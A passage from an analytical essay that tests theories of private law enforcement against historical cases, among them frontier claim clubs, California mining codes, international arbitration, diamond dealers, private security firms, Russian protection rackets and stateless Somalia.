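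Charles Richards, a Fort Dodge lawyer, described what happened to two men who ignored the claim club in 1856. J. H. Busey and S. J. Carr settled with their families on land that members had claimed but not improved, and federal land officers accepted their applications. Nearly the whole club marched out to remove them. Carr and his wife stood armed in their doorway, and the crowd left him alone after he threatened to shoot the first man inside his fence. Busey let the men come close while they talked, and they tied him up, tarred and feathered him, and whipped him. A court later convicted four of the leaders and fined them a nominal sum, and the club ended.

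Richards was Carr's lawyer and wrote forty years later, so he was hardly impartial. But his claim that most members were speculators fits the land records.

### Gold on public land

In January 1848 a carpenter found gold at a sawmill in California, which American troops had occupied during the war with Mexico. The military governor, Colonel Mason, abolished Mexican mining law the next month and did not replace it. He could hardly have enforced a new law, because soldiers earned $7 a month and many deserted for the gold fields.

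Umbeck (1977) reports in *The California Gold Rush* that there were between 5,000 and 10,000 miners by the end of 1848. Nearly all carried guns, yet observers reported little violence. Gold was plentiful, so a miner lost less by moving upstream than by fighting. In 1849 tens of thousands more people arrived, good ground became scarce, and miners began to hold meetings.

In one camp of about fifty people, two men's diggings came close together and they argued about how large a claim could be. Their friends asked everyone to meet that evening. The miners elected a chairman, marked out a district about three miles long and two miles wide, and fixed the size of a claim. The code at another camp, Jackass Gulch, had these rules:

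- A miner could occupy one claim of up to 100 feet square. To hold a claim by purchase, he needed a bill of sale and two disinterested witnesses.
- He had to post a notice on the claim and renew it every ten days until there was enough water to work it.
- Once there was water, he lost the claim if he stayed away for five days without a good reason, such as illness.
- A jury of five settled disputes.

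If a miner kept such rules, his neighbours would help him drive off intruders. If he broke them, anyone could take his claim.

### Umbeck's argument from force

In *Might Makes Rights* (1981), Umbeck argued that the mining camps' codes divided the land the way fighting would have. McDowell explains Umbeck's reasoning in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (2012). Each miner could spend his time digging or fighting for more ground, and he would fight until the extra ground was worth less than the digging time he lost. Rational miners would foresee the result, skip the fighting and write the same claim sizes into their code. They required each man to keep working his claim so that enough people would be there to defend everyone's ground.

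Suppose ten equally strong miners share a riverbank 400 feet long. If one man has 130 feet and the others have 30 each, the others have a good reason to challenge him. If everyone has 40 feet, nobody has much to gain from a fight. If ten more equally strong miners arrive, each claim should shrink to 20 feet for the same reason.

Something like this happened on one crowded river bar, where miners without claims outnumbered the holders, called a meeting and voted to cut each claim to 40 feet. Umbeck thinks majority votes worked because, if all miners shot about equally well, the majority would have won a battle anyway. This is plausible, but Carr and his wife held off a much larger crowd at Fort Dodge because nobody wanted to be the first man shot. The miners on the river bar also chose their new claims in order of arrival, which left a crowd of latecomers with nothing. A shared belief in "first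 come, first served" better explains why the latecomers accepted this than equal ability to shoot does.

The economists Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson give such beliefs more weight, and object that Americans rarely fought one another over claims. That is weak evidence against Umbeck, because his theory predicts that miners would agree in order to avoid fighting. McDowell objects more convincingly that a man who fights with guns risks his life, so he can't simply weigh that risk against a few hours of digging.

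McDowell also doubts that American values can explain the codes. Back East, the same people had accepted laws that let an owner buy as much land as he liked and leave it idle. She thinks the first miners developed customs in 1848, before they held any meetings, and that later miners treated these customs as the standard. Miners in Brazil in the 1980s had similar temporary claims, which suggests that the system came more from the nature of surface gold than from American culture.

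Force does help explain who could mine at all. McDowell notes that Americans used it to expel other ethnic groups from the diggings. The majority had little reason to offer a share to a group that couldn't defend itself.

### Rules that also served claim jumpers

Umbeck describes the codes as contracts that gave miners secure property. In *Order Without Law*, Clay and Wright (2004) conclude instead that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim jumpers, who took over other people's claims, as with those of claim holders. Their evidence, described in *Gold Rush Legacy* (2012), is a collection of codes from 147 districts, about 30% of all the mining codes. They concentrated on 52 early ones, from 1850 to 1852.

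| Provision | Number of the 52 codes |
|---|---|
| Size of a claim | 52 |
| Number of claims a person could occupy | 47 |
| Duty to work the claim | 42 |
| Sale or transfer | 36 |
| Settling disputes | 24 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| Definition of an abandoned claim | 4 |

Most codes required a miner to work his claim, but very few defined when he had abandoned it, so miners and courts had to argue about what counted as work and as a good excuse for stopping. McDowell compares an early claim to an armchair in a crowded Starbucks, where you can leave your coat on the chair while you fetch another coffee, but somebody else will sit down if you are away too long.

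Miners had good reasons to accept this. Most claims turned out to be poor, so a miner dug long enough to find out and then moved on. He might hold a claim one week and need one the next. People without claims could usually vote at meetings, and they had no reason to let early arrivals keep a whole district. McDowell argues that even claim holders could easily imagine themselves as jumpers. According to Clay and Wright, jumping an abandoned claim was lawful and was the most common way to acquire a claim.

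The two sides also disagree about how secure claims were in practice. Umbeck points out that miners spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices, and that some claims sold for thousands. Clay and Wright find chronic insecurity and constant litigation. They may disagree partly because they looked at different kinds of mining. McDowell says that miners on small claims largely regulated themselves, but companies that diverted whole rivers often ended up in court. The largest investments therefore relied partly on the state.

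### Homicide in the cattle towns

Anderson and Hill support their picture of a peaceful West with Robert Dykstra's count of homicides in five Kansas cattle towns. He found 45 between 1870 and 1885, an average of 1.5 per town in each cattle-trading season, and no town had more than five in a year. These counts are low partly because the towns were small. If a town had 1,500 residents, 1.5 killings a year would be a rate of 100 per 100,000 people, about ten times the American rate in the 1970s.

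Mises Wire's *The violent and wild west after all?* describes research by Randolph Roth, who used high murder rates on the California and Oregon frontiers to argue that the West was very violent. The usual objection is that rates for small populations are unreliable. In a town of 1,500, a single killing raises the yearly rate by 67 per 100,000, so a few killings in one summer are weak evidence.

Combining the years largely solves this problem. With 45 killings and an average population of 1,500, the underlying rate would be between about 70 and 135, allowing for chance alone. How many visiting cowboys to count is a bigger uncertainty. If they doubled the population all year, the rate would fall to 50. It would fall to 10 only if the towns had averaged about 15,000 people.

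The count is a poor test of private enforcement in any case. Abilene, one of the five towns, had no killings until it hired law officers. Anderson and Hill cite this against the officers, but it also means that every killing in the town happened while it had a public force.

### The Omaha club and the Johnson County War

The Omaha Claim Club began in July 1854 with a limit of 320 acres per member, a judge, a clerk, a recorder and its own sheriff, according to *Omaha Illustrated*. By 1857 it had between 100 and 200 members, and they were using it to keep actual settlers off public land. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Morton* (1870) records that they burned down settlers' cabins and marched the owners to the land office under armed guard to withdraw their applications. If a man refused, they tied a rope around his neck and threw him into the Missouri River, pulled him out and threw him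 in again until he agreed.

A settler named Baker acquired title to 160 acres near Omaha on 10 August 1857. Roswell Pierce claimed the same land under the club's rules. He and other members told Baker they would hang or drown him unless he signed it over, and Baker signed that day. Pierce later failed to repay a loan from Morton, a New York banker, who tried to collect the debt from the land. Baker sued in 1860. Ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Baker's deed to Pierce was void because he had signed it in fear for his life, and that his right to the land came before Morton's.

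Baker could hardly have asked the local authorities for help, because the people who ran Omaha's government also ran the club, which was the private enforcer. The county sheriff, the mayor of Omaha, the secretary of the territory and both officials of the federal land office held high positions in it.

In 1892 a group of Wyoming stock growers, who also had friends in government, entered Johnson County with hired gunmen to wipe out the cattle thieves they believed lived there. The county sheriff led a large number of residents in resisting them. Anderson and Hill say that little can be learned about private enforcement from this "war", because the invaders had the state government's tacit approval and used it to block the county's requests for outside help. They see it as a fight between a state and a local government.

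That dismissal is too quick, because private cattle owners had gathered the gunmen and chosen the target. Their influence over the state government made them more dangerous by cutting their opponents off from help. The victims in both Johnson County and Omaha needed an enforcer independent of their attackers. Johnson County's sheriff was independent, but Omaha's belonged to the claim club.

### Whether anyone could choose an enforcer

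Few frontier settlers could switch enforcers without moving. *Cash Sales, 1820-1840* reports that Iowa usually had one claim club in each township. A mining code bound everyone in the district, including people who arrived after the meeting, which is why Clay and Wright reject Umbeck's description of the codes as contracts. There were many associations, but each usually had a monopoly in its own territory.

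Miners had a stronger remedy than moving away. If enough of them disliked the rules, they could post notices, hold a meeting and vote to form a separate district without the old district's consent. This probably discouraged bad rules. But a miner who wanted to leave alone still had to find a new place to dig.

Colorado came closer to real competition. In 1860 miners' courts, people's courts, a self-declared provisional government and the government of Kansas all claimed authority over overlapping territory there. People took their cases to whichever they preferred. The courts accepted one another's judgments, heard appeals from one another and handed over criminals. According to an 1882 account quoted by Anderson and Hill, there was much less crime during the two years of this arrangement than in the two years after regular government began.

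The account includes no figures, and a growing population could have increased crime under any system. Still, Colorado is good evidence that overlapping courts can cooperate for a while. It is less clear how they would have behaved if one court had refused to accept an important judgment.

Shelby County, in the Republic of Texas, is the clearest case of armed rivals in one place. In 1839 a loose band later known as the Moderators was forging land papers, stealing horses and killing people. Other residents formed the Regulators to stop them, but criminals soon joined the Regulators. By one resident's account, the county was about equally divided between the two sides. They fought until 1844, killed 18 people, and stopped only when President Sam Houston sent in the militia, whereas Nozick expected evenly matched agencies to agree on a common court. Neither group was much like a firm with paying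 customers, and Anderson and Hill accept that private order failed there.

### How federal law absorbed the associations

In 1851 California's legislature told judges to consider miners' local customs in mining cases. In 1866 Congress opened public mineral land to miners and let them buy their claims for $5 an acre plus the cost of a survey, provided they had followed the local rules. Further laws in 1870 and 1872 largely confirmed this system. By 1867 miners had used the 1866 law to obtain title to only four claims, and California's gold output had barely changed. Umbeck infers that the miners' own rules already gave them most of what they needed. That seems fair, although state courts had been helping to enforce those rules for fifteen years.

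In 1841 Congress gave squatters a general right to buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price. Claim clubs survived because settlers still needed someone to record claims before the government sold the land, and because many members wanted more land than the law allowed. Encyclopedia Dubuque says that clubs usually lasted only a few years, until federal officials took control, and that people kept founding them until about 1870.

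Most members joined the clubs to protect their claims until they could buy or sell them, so the clubs' short lives are not evidence that they were unstable. But the clubs are a weak test of whether private enforcement can last. Members had little reason to fight for control of an organisation that would soon have nothing to do, and they needed each other's help most at the auction, near the end of the club's life. The Fort Dodge club lasted 23 months, which is too short to reveal consolidation as slow as Iceland's, where chieftains shared the island for generations before the first regional lords appeared.

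## Commercial arbitration and private security inside modern states

Federal officials took over the claim clubs' work within a few years, but private judges and guards have thrived inside modern states. Companies from different countries usually take their disputes to private arbitrators, and in several countries security guards outnumber the police. Both industries have many competing firms, and clients can leave one for another far more easily than an Icelandic servant or a California miner could. But all these firms operate under a state, so it is hard to tell how much of their good behaviour depends on it.

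### A gas contract and an unpaid award

*How Important is State Enforcement for Trade?* (Leeson, 2008) cites an estimate that 90% of international commercial contracts contain an arbitration clause. Parties choose arbitration mainly to avoid each other's home courts. They can choose the place, the law and the arbitrators, and they have many providers to choose from. In a survey by the law firm White & Case (2025), people who work in arbitration named 66 different sets of rules they liked to use.

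A recent dispute shows what happens when the loser of an arbitration refuses to pay. In 2019 the Russian company Gazprom agreed to pay Naftogaz, Ukraine's state gas company, for room in its pipelines whether or not Gazprom used it. The contract required arbitration of disputes under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris. According to Euromaidan Press' *Naftogaz wins $1.4 billion Gazprom case* (2026), Gazprom stopped meeting its obligations in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion, and Naftogaz began an arbitration that September.

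Gazprom wrote to the ICC to dispute the clause and then took no part. The arbitrators, sitting in Zurich, went ahead without it and in June 2025 ordered it to pay $1.37 billion. Gazprom asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to cancel the award, arguing that two of the arbitrators were biased. The court held that Gazprom had lost the right to complain because it had not objected during the arbitration (George and Glasl, 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court rules that non-participating respondent forfeited right*).

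Naftogaz then had a valid award but had not been paid, and arbitrators cannot seize property. Under the New York Convention of 1958, the winner can take an award to the courts of any member state where the loser has property. The court must enforce it without retrying the case, apart from a few exceptions such as an unfair procedure or a conflict with the country's public policy. UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations body for trade law, lists 172 parties to the treaty as of August 2026. Somalia, Yemen and North Korea are among the few countries that have not joined.

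Naftogaz tried to enforce its award against Gazprom in Kazakhstan. In May 2026 a special commercial court in Astana recognised the award, but the justice ministry said it would not enforce the decision because the case had "no legal connection to the country". The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Court Overturns $1.4Bln Naftogaz Arbitration Award Against Gazprom* (2026) reports that in July the court reversed itself and ruled that it had no jurisdiction.

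Naftogaz has had more success with a separate award of about $5 billion against the Russian state for property it lost in Crimea. By March 2026 it was trying to enforce the award in ten jurisdictions. In September, Norwegian authorities seized a Russian expedition and passenger ship at a mining settlement on Svalbard, as Topçular (2026) reports in *Norveç, Rus gemisine el koydu*. By October, courts in Finland and Austria had frozen Russian assets worth about $500 million, according to BlackSeaNews' *Російську нерухомість арештовують у Європі для стягнення компенсації Нафтогазу за Крим*. The frozen assets are worth about a tenth of the award and have yet to be sold.

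State officials carried out all these seizures, and states can also withhold enforcement. *Swiss Supreme Court holds that Ukraine sanctions trigger statutory deferral of claim* (Gottlieb and Glasl, 2026) describes a company that won a London arbitration but could not collect in Switzerland because its Russian shareholder was under Swiss sanctions. Governments therefore decide which arbitration awards are enforced, even though private arbitrators can rule on almost any commercial dispute.

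### How often losers pay

Few losers resist as long as Gazprom. White & Case asked people in the industry how often losers pay voluntarily. The table combines some of the answers, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Who lost | Never or rarely pay | Sometimes pay | Often or almost always pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company or individual | 16% | 44% | 40% |
| State, in World Bank (ICSID) arbitration | 26% | 40% | 34% |
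| State or state company, in other arbitration | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Either side, after an agreed settlement | 8% | 20% | 71% |

Older figures suggest that losers complied much more often. The School of International Arbitration's *2008 Corporate Attitudes* (2008) surveyed 129 large corporations. Lawyers at 84% of them said that losers paid voluntarily in more than three quarters of their cases. Only 11% of cases needed enforcement proceedings, according to a summary by Mondaq (2008). The ICC once estimated that losers complied with 90% of its awards.

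The two surveys differ too much to show that compliance has collapsed. The 2008 survey asked experienced corporations about shares of cases, while the newer one asked a much wider group for general impressions. Some respondents told White & Case that their answers reflected perception more than experience, and one bad case can affect a lawyer's view for years. Proper records are also rare, and only 29% of arbitration institutions tracked their awards in 2008. Most private parties that lose probably pay without a court order, but the share could be well below 90%.

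"Voluntary" also covers a good deal of bargaining. In the 2008 survey, 40% of the corporations had negotiated a settlement after an award to avoid the expense of enforcing it abroad. Mistelis, in *The Settlement-Enforcement Dynamic in International Arbitration*, reports that among companies that went to court, 44% recovered the full award and 60% recovered at least 76% of it. A winner who knows those odds may accept 80% of the award if it is paid immediately. The amount they settle for depends on what a judge would probably do, even though no judge is involved.

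### What the Convention did for trade

Leeson tried to measure how much the threat of state enforcement adds to trade. He used figures for trade between 157 countries from 1950 to 1999, which gave him about 175,000 observations. His gravity model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. He also allowed for things like a shared language, border, currency or colonial past. In simplified form, his equation is:

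log(trade) = a + b₁ × (both countries in the Convention) + b₂ × (only one in it) + everything else

Each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't. Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient of b multiplies trade by eᵇ. Leeson found that b₁ was 0.325, so trade was 38% higher when both countries belonged. It was 15% higher when only one did. The 38% increase is about as large as the effect of a common language, but a regional trade agreement raised trade by 164% and a shared currency by nearly 200%. Leeson concludes that state enforcement helps trade but is less essential than most economists assume.

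The estimate is fragile, and the plausible range is wider than 15% to 38%. Leeson's main version assumes that each country's unexplained tendency to trade stays the same for fifty years. When he let it change from decade to decade, b₁ fell to −0.26, which would mean that membership reduced trade by 23%. He suspects that countries joined because their trade was doing badly, and he found some evidence for this but had no good way to correct for it. When he looked only at the years before 1970, the effect was close to zero.

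Even a precise figure would be weak evidence about a world without state courts, because countries outside the Convention still had courts and police. A cheated exporter could sue in the buyer's own country, though that might be unpleasant, and an older treaty, the Geneva Convention of 1927, already required its members to enforce some foreign awards. So Leeson measured the value of adding one legal remedy to a world that already had many.

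Leeson suggests that private arrangements, such as the letter of credit, account for much of the rest. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the seller once he produces documents showing he has shipped the goods, so he doesn't have to trust the buyer. The seller still has to trust the bank, though, and people trust banks partly because they can sue them.

### Diamond dealers and the threat of expulsion

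Some traders rely on the state much less. In a well-known 1992 study, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described how New York's diamond dealers settle disputes. Dealers often hand over very valuable stones on credit after only a handshake and a few words of Yiddish. The stones are easy to hide and resell, and a court could take years to award damages, by which time a cheated dealer might be bankrupt.

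Members of the Diamond Dealers Club promise to bring their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, who are fellow dealers. The club can fine or suspend a member who goes to court instead. If the loser doesn't pay, the club posts his name for other dealers to see and informs diamond exchanges in other countries, and he loses his business because nobody trusts him with stones. Many of the dealers were Orthodox Jews who also shared synagogues and family ties, so a cheat could lose his standing there too. Drahozal's *Private Ordering and International Commercial Arbitration* describes the other trade associations Bernstein studied in similar terms, with judges from the industry and expulsion as the usual threat.

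This is close to the system that the medieval merchant courts are supposed to have had, but the evidence that it worked is much better here. The dealers still relied partly on the state, though. New York courts would enforce the club's awards if a member asked, and a dealer who ran off with the stones had committed a crime.

The system has since weakened. Barak Richman, a legal scholar who later studied the same dealers, links this to changes in the business. Much of the cutting and trading moved to India, customers found prices online, and New York's middlemen earned less. As membership lost value, dealers had more reason to cheat.

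The earlier example of repeated dealings, in which honesty earned 3 a year and cheating earned 5 once and 1 a year afterwards, shows how this can happen. If honest income falls from 3 to 2, honesty is worthwhile only for members who value next year's income at least three quarters as much as this year's, instead of half. Some members who used to pay their debts will now find it more profitable to disappear, even though they are no less honest than before and the club's rules are the same.

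Expulsion therefore works best in a profitable trade that is hard to enter. As Cowen and Sutter warned, such a trade is also where a club can most easily overcharge customers or keep out rivals.

### Security guards and the police

Private security firms come closer to Friedman's agencies because they sell physical protection. In the early 2020s, the United States had about 1.2 million security guards and roughly 800,000 police officers and detectives. In the United Kingdom, around 400,000 people were licensed to work in private security, compared with about 170,000 police officers. South Africa had more than half a million active registered guards, while its police service employed fewer than 200,000 people.

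These numbers exaggerate the guards' importance, since many of them work part time or spend the day at a reception desk. They also have far less legal power than police officers. In England, a guard can usually arrest somebody only where any other citizen could, for a fairly serious offence when no police officer is available to do it. Most American states let shops detain a suspected thief briefly. Guards who go further risk a lawsuit or prosecution for assault or false imprisonment, and their employers may have to pay damages. (American guards do have one advantage over the police, because the constitutional limits on searches generally don't apply to private people.)

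The state also decides who may provide private security. In the United Kingdom, a contract guard who works without a licence commits a crime. South Africa requires both guards and firms to register. Rules in the United States vary by state, and some states require very little.

South Africa has the closest equivalent to Tannahelp and Dawn Defense, the rival protection firms in Friedman's hypothetical example. Many householders there pay a firm to send armed guards when an alarm goes off. Neighbours may use different firms, and a dissatisfied customer can switch without moving house. These rival firms can protect neighbouring homes for years without fighting each other, as Friedman predicted.

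But the firms don't have the powers that would bring them into conflict. If one firm's client accuses another firm's client of theft, neither firm can try the accused, punish him or collect a fine by force, so they call the police. If guards from one firm attacked guards from the other, the police would arrest them, and both firms could lose their registration. The law therefore keeps security firms from reaching the conflicting verdicts with which Nozick's argument begins.

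The largest private security firms have been merging. Two large American firms merged in 2016 to form Allied Universal, which then bought several others. In 2020 the Canadian firm GardaWorld made a hostile bid for G4S, a British company with more than 500,000 employees. Allied Universal outbid GardaWorld and bought G4S in 2021 for about £3.8 billion. The combined company had about 800,000 employees, more than most armies.

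The market is not close to a monopoly, because thousands of small firms still compete with the giants, including more than 10,000 registered security businesses in South Africa. The takeover contest for G4S is more revealing for how it ended than for its size, because two companies that employ armed men settled it in an auction under British takeover rules, and the loser accepted the result. The winner gained contracts and staff, but no power to stop new firms from opening.

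Modern arbitration and private security are good evidence that many judges and guards can serve the same population peacefully when the state has final authority over the use of force. But we can't infer from them what the same firms would do if that authority were open to contest.

### Disputes that never reach the courts

Defenders of private law reply that the state's role is smaller than it looks, because most disputes never get to a court. Leeson's *One More Time With Feeling* argues against the shadow of the state in modern arbitration as well as medieval trade. Benson's *Contractual nullification of economically-detrimental state-made laws* (2006) lists ways people make promises believable without the state. Business owners in Vietnam, for example, inspected a new partner's factory and asked other traders about him. They then tried a small deal, and risked larger sums only after several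 had gone well. Benson admits that building trust like this can be slow and uncertain, but a stranger in a hurry can leave a deposit with someone both sides trust, or pay a reputable firm to vouch for him.

Counting court cases can miss the courts' influence, because a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. Leeson acknowledges in his study of trade that the ICC's 90% compliance rate may only show that the Convention is effective, because losers know what will happen if they refuse to comply.

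Suppose a company owes $10 million under an arbitration award. If it refuses to pay, it will spend $1 million on lawyers, and there is an 80% chance that a court somewhere will take the $10 million anyway. Refusing costs it $9 million on average, so it will pay if a bad reputation would cost it more than $1 million. Without courts, it will pay only if a bad reputation would cost it more than $10 million. Nearly all companies would therefore pay today whether most of them stood to lose $3 million of business by refusing or $20 million. If the courts closed, nearly all would stop paying in the first case, but little would change in the second.

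To tell these cases apart, we need to compare losers who face different levels of legal threat. White & Case's survey allows a rough comparison, because legal immunity protects much of a state's property abroad and makes it harder to collect from a state than from a company. States do seem to pay less willingly, but the gap is small. For the two kinds of arbitration against states, 33% and 34% of respondents said that losing states often or almost always pay, against 40% for private losers. Those two kinds have nearly identical results despite their different enforcement systems. This modestly supports the defenders, since compliance doesn't seem to follow the strength of the legal threat very closely. The support would be stronger if the survey had used payment records, and if any of these losers had been entirely safe from courts.

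The Convention also supports the defenders' case. As Leeson notes, no authority above the member states makes them honour it, yet courts in many countries routinely enforce awards against their own companies. But each state is the only enforcer in its own territory, so this is cooperation among monopolists, like the arrangements between the two crowns on the Anglo-Scottish border. Kazakhstan's justice ministry could refuse to help Naftogaz, which had no other enforcer to turn to there.

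The defenders' reply is fairly good for debts but much weaker for violence, because a boycott has little effect on people who can take what others refuse to sell them. Russia in the 1990s is more informative about violence than today's security firms are, because businesses there needed protection that the state could no longer reliably provide.

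## Private protection in Russia and Somalia when the state was weak

In the late 1980s the Soviet Union began to allow small private businesses, and gangs of former boxers, wrestlers and weightlifters were soon charging the owners for protection. The owners rarely went to the police. Many owners had earned their starting money in illegal trade, and many officers disapproved of private business. In *Who Is Strong When the State Is Weak* (1998), the sociologist Vadim Volkov cites estimates that one extortion victim in four complained to the police and one racketeer in eleven went to prison.

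As private trade grew, firms needed protection from customers who didn't pay and suppliers who broke contracts, as well as from thugs. The state courts couldn't enforce judgments against either customers or suppliers. Federico Varese, another sociologist, compared Russia with Sicily, where the mafia emerged in the nineteenth century. He argued that in both places many people wanted protection that the state didn't provide, and many men trained in violence were looking for work. Volkov adds that Russian gangs lacked the family ties that held the Sicilian mafia together, so he expected the Russian protection trade to change much faster.

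### How a firm got a roof

Russians called a protector a *krysha*, or roof. Volkov describes three stages in its relationship with a client. At first a gang "got" cash from a firm and kept other gangs away. Later it "controlled" the firm, installing its own bookkeeper, supervising the main deals and taking 20% to 30% of the profit. Finally it "held a share", investing its own money, putting somebody on the board and taking up to half the profit.

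A roof also recovered debts, for half the amount owed, and dealt with officials. It could get a client a licence or a tax exemption, or send fire inspectors to harass a competitor. Police and security officers sold the same services illegally, so a firm might have a gang roof, a police roof or a KGB roof.

Nobody knows how many Russian firms paid for protection. According to an official report from early 1994, cited in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *"Protection" in Russia*, 70% to 90% of private enterprises and banks in major cities paid 10% to 20% of their turnover. The payment figure is hard to believe as an average, because a firm with a 10% profit margin would have handed over all of its profit or more. In a 1996–97 survey that Volkov prefers, 53% of entrepreneurs admitted paying regularly for protection, and some of that money went to lawful companies.

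### When two clients fell out

Before two firms signed a large contract, each asked the other, "Whom do you work with?" Their roofs then held a meeting, or *strelka*. Each roof checked that the other belonged to the group it named and found out how strong that group was. The firms signed only after the roofs had guaranteed the deal to each other. If one firm later broke the contract, the roofs met again to agree on how to repair the damage. If they couldn't agree, they might fight in a *razborka*, or showdown.

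This is much like Friedman's story of Tannahelp and Dawn Defense, except for the guns. The gangs also had the reason he gives for avoiding a fight, since a long war would have damaged the businesses that paid both of them. But Friedman's agencies take their dispute to an arbitrator, while the roofs usually settled theirs directly after checking how well armed the other was. A weak roof with an honest client probably had to give way fairly often, as Cowen and Sutter would expect.

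Reputation made violence less necessary, and gang names became trade marks. A leader let smaller crews use his name in return for a share of their income. In one case a young man killed the manager of a St Petersburg airport for $500 and the right to say he belonged to the Murmansk group, a right worth much more to him than the cash.

A new gang needed permission from an established leader to use such a name. According to Volkov, other gangs wiped out crews that worked without one, or the police jailed them and reported a victory over organised crime. Cowen and Sutter's imaginary newcomer, Young Guns, would have been treated in much the same way.

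A firm could leave its roof, but doing so was risky. Marginal Revolution's *Violence and Economy Building* (2004), a short account of Volkov's later book, explains that a gang regarded a firm it protected as its turf. The owner could hardly look for a cheaper protector in secret once the gang's bookkeeper was in the office, and if the gang owned shares, he would have had to buy it out.

Lawful security companies gave some clients an alternative to gangs. They charged 15% to 40% of a debt to recover it, while gangs took 50%. One such company, Alex, clashed with a St Petersburg gang over a well-known client. On the second day after Alex's guards moved in, the gang made threats by phone. It then called a meeting and finally threw a grenade into Alex's office, but Alex kept the client. A company with a protector like Alex could switch protectors, but a market trader probably couldn't.

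### Fewer gangs or a stronger state

The gangs consolidated to some extent. In 1991 a St Petersburg leader, Malyshev, united many smaller crews under his name. Yet the police count of organised criminal groups rose from 952 that year to 6,743 in 1996. Better counting may explain part of the rise. The franchises also make any count ambiguous, because ten crews that rent one man's name could be counted as ten enforcers or one.

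Meanwhile the state created competitors for the gangs with a law of March 1992 that let private companies sell protection. By the end of 1997 Russia had about 10,200 such companies with 140,600 employees. Most were tiny, but former officers of the KGB, the police and army intelligence ran the large ones and still had friends and sources in their old services.

The line between gangs and police was often unclear. A leader of the Tambov gang ran one of St Petersburg's best-known security companies and hired policemen to work for it. In Moscow, a special police unit guarded the gang leader Vasily Naumov under a formal contract until a rival group killed him in January 1997.

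Writing in 1998, Volkov couldn't tell whether the state would regain control. The new companies' ties to the state could help it do so, but the companies also made their money from the danger that gangs posed. His book *Violent Entrepreneurs* (2016 edition) centres on the competition between gangs, private companies and armed officials. According to Marginal Revolution's account of the book, the former officers pushed out the earlier gangsters, which opened the way for the state to reclaim its monopoly.

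That is roughly what happened after about 2000. *Threats to Property Rights in Russia* (Gans-Morse, 2012) reports a sharp decline in extortion rackets and contract killings. Firms rarely hired criminals anymore, and they took their disputes to courts and lawyers. Officials became the main threat to their property. By 2007, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor, the people who collected protection money were "more likely to be wearing a uniform".

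Nozick's prediction fits only part of this. No gang or company beat the others and grew into a government. The state kept its army, prisons and secret police throughout, so it remained the largest armed organisation in the country, and it absorbed much of the protection trade when it recovered. Some of the successful gangsters had already moved into ordinary business. By 1998 the Tambov gang owned much of the company that dominated the fuel market in and around St Petersburg.

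### Somali customary law and hired gunmen

Somalia's state disappeared much more completely than Russia's. In January 1991, clan-based rebel groups drove out the dictator Siad Barre, and none could replace him. Somalis fell back on *xeer*, customary law that covers marriage, war, contracts between clans, and the use of water and pasture. Its rules on compensation, called *diya*, apply to killing and theft.

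A Somali man belongs to a group of relatives who pay and receive compensation together. The traditional compensation for killing a man is a hundred camels. If the killer's group has 500 men, each owes a fifth of a camel, so each man has a reason to restrain a violent cousin. But the same relatives can fight together. International Alert (2021) calls this a paradox of Somali politics, since leaders use clan ties to raise militias while clan elders do most of the peacemaking.

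In the towns, people also paid for armed protection. Clan militias guarded their own territory, and hired gunmen protected markets, ports and convoys. *Somalia's evolving political market place* describes the armed groups of the 1990s as a "competitive oligopoly" that lived by looting, extortion, seizing land and manipulating aid.

Ahmad (2015), in *The Security Bazaar*, interviewed merchants who paid for protection. As the number of factions grew, so did the number of checkpoints on the roads. A drive from Mogadishu that should have taken 15 minutes took five or six hours. The head of Coca-Cola in Mogadishu could have produced 285,000 cases a month but made only 15,000, because he couldn't sell Coke outside the city. The company that ran the port of El Ma'an hired 1,000 gunmen of its own and spent 80% of its revenue on security.

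A simple model shows why protection became more expensive when there were more militias. Suppose the number of trucks on a road each day is 100 minus the total toll in dollars. A single militia that held the whole road would earn the most by charging $50, which would let it collect $2,500 from 50 trucks. If four militias each held a stretch and set their own tolls, each would charge $20. A driver would then pay $80, only 20 trucks would pass, and the four militias would collect $1,600 between them. The total toll would be higher because each militia would ignore the revenue the others lose when its toll keeps trucks off the road.

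Friedman expects rival agencies to undercut one another because a customer needs only one of them. A Somali truck driver needed permission from every militia along his route, so more rivals meant higher prices for him.

### Whether Somalis were better off

Leeson (2007), in *Better off stateless*, compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of Barre's rule with figures from 2000 to 2005. He counted 14 improvements, two declines and one measure that stayed the same, and he judged the change in average income unclear. These are some of the results:

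| | 1985–90 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People living on under $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| People with access to water | 29% | 29% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
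| School enrolment | 13% | 7.5% |
| Income per person (adjusted for prices) | $836 | $600 |

Leeson argues that the older income figure is inflated because factory managers exaggerated their output, much of the rest was military equipment, and foreign aid was worth 58% of national income in the mid-1980s. He also attributes the fall in schooling to the loss of aid, which had paid for nearly all schooling.

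Leeson's choice of dates favours his conclusion. Barre's government was among the worst in Africa, and civil war had begun in the north in 1988. Leeson leaves out the war and famine that followed the government's fall, which killed about 300,000 people. He can reasonably say that he wants to study statelessness and not civil war, but anyone deciding whether to risk statelessness would want to know how likely civil war is.

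He compares Somalia with its neighbours to check whether it would have improved anyway. Somalia did better than Kenya and Djibouti on life expectancy and infant deaths, but Ethiopia did better than Somalia on both. Ethiopia also lost a brutal dictatorship in 1991, but a new government replaced it. So Somalia's improvement may have come more from losing a terrible government than from having none.

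Another difficulty is that Somali emigrants sent home between $500 million and $1 billion a year. If the country had eight million people, that was $60 to $125 each, when average income at market prices was $226. Leeson replies that Barre had outlawed the network that carried these payments, so its growth was partly a result of the state's collapse. His point about the network is fair, but the emigrants earned the money in countries with governments.

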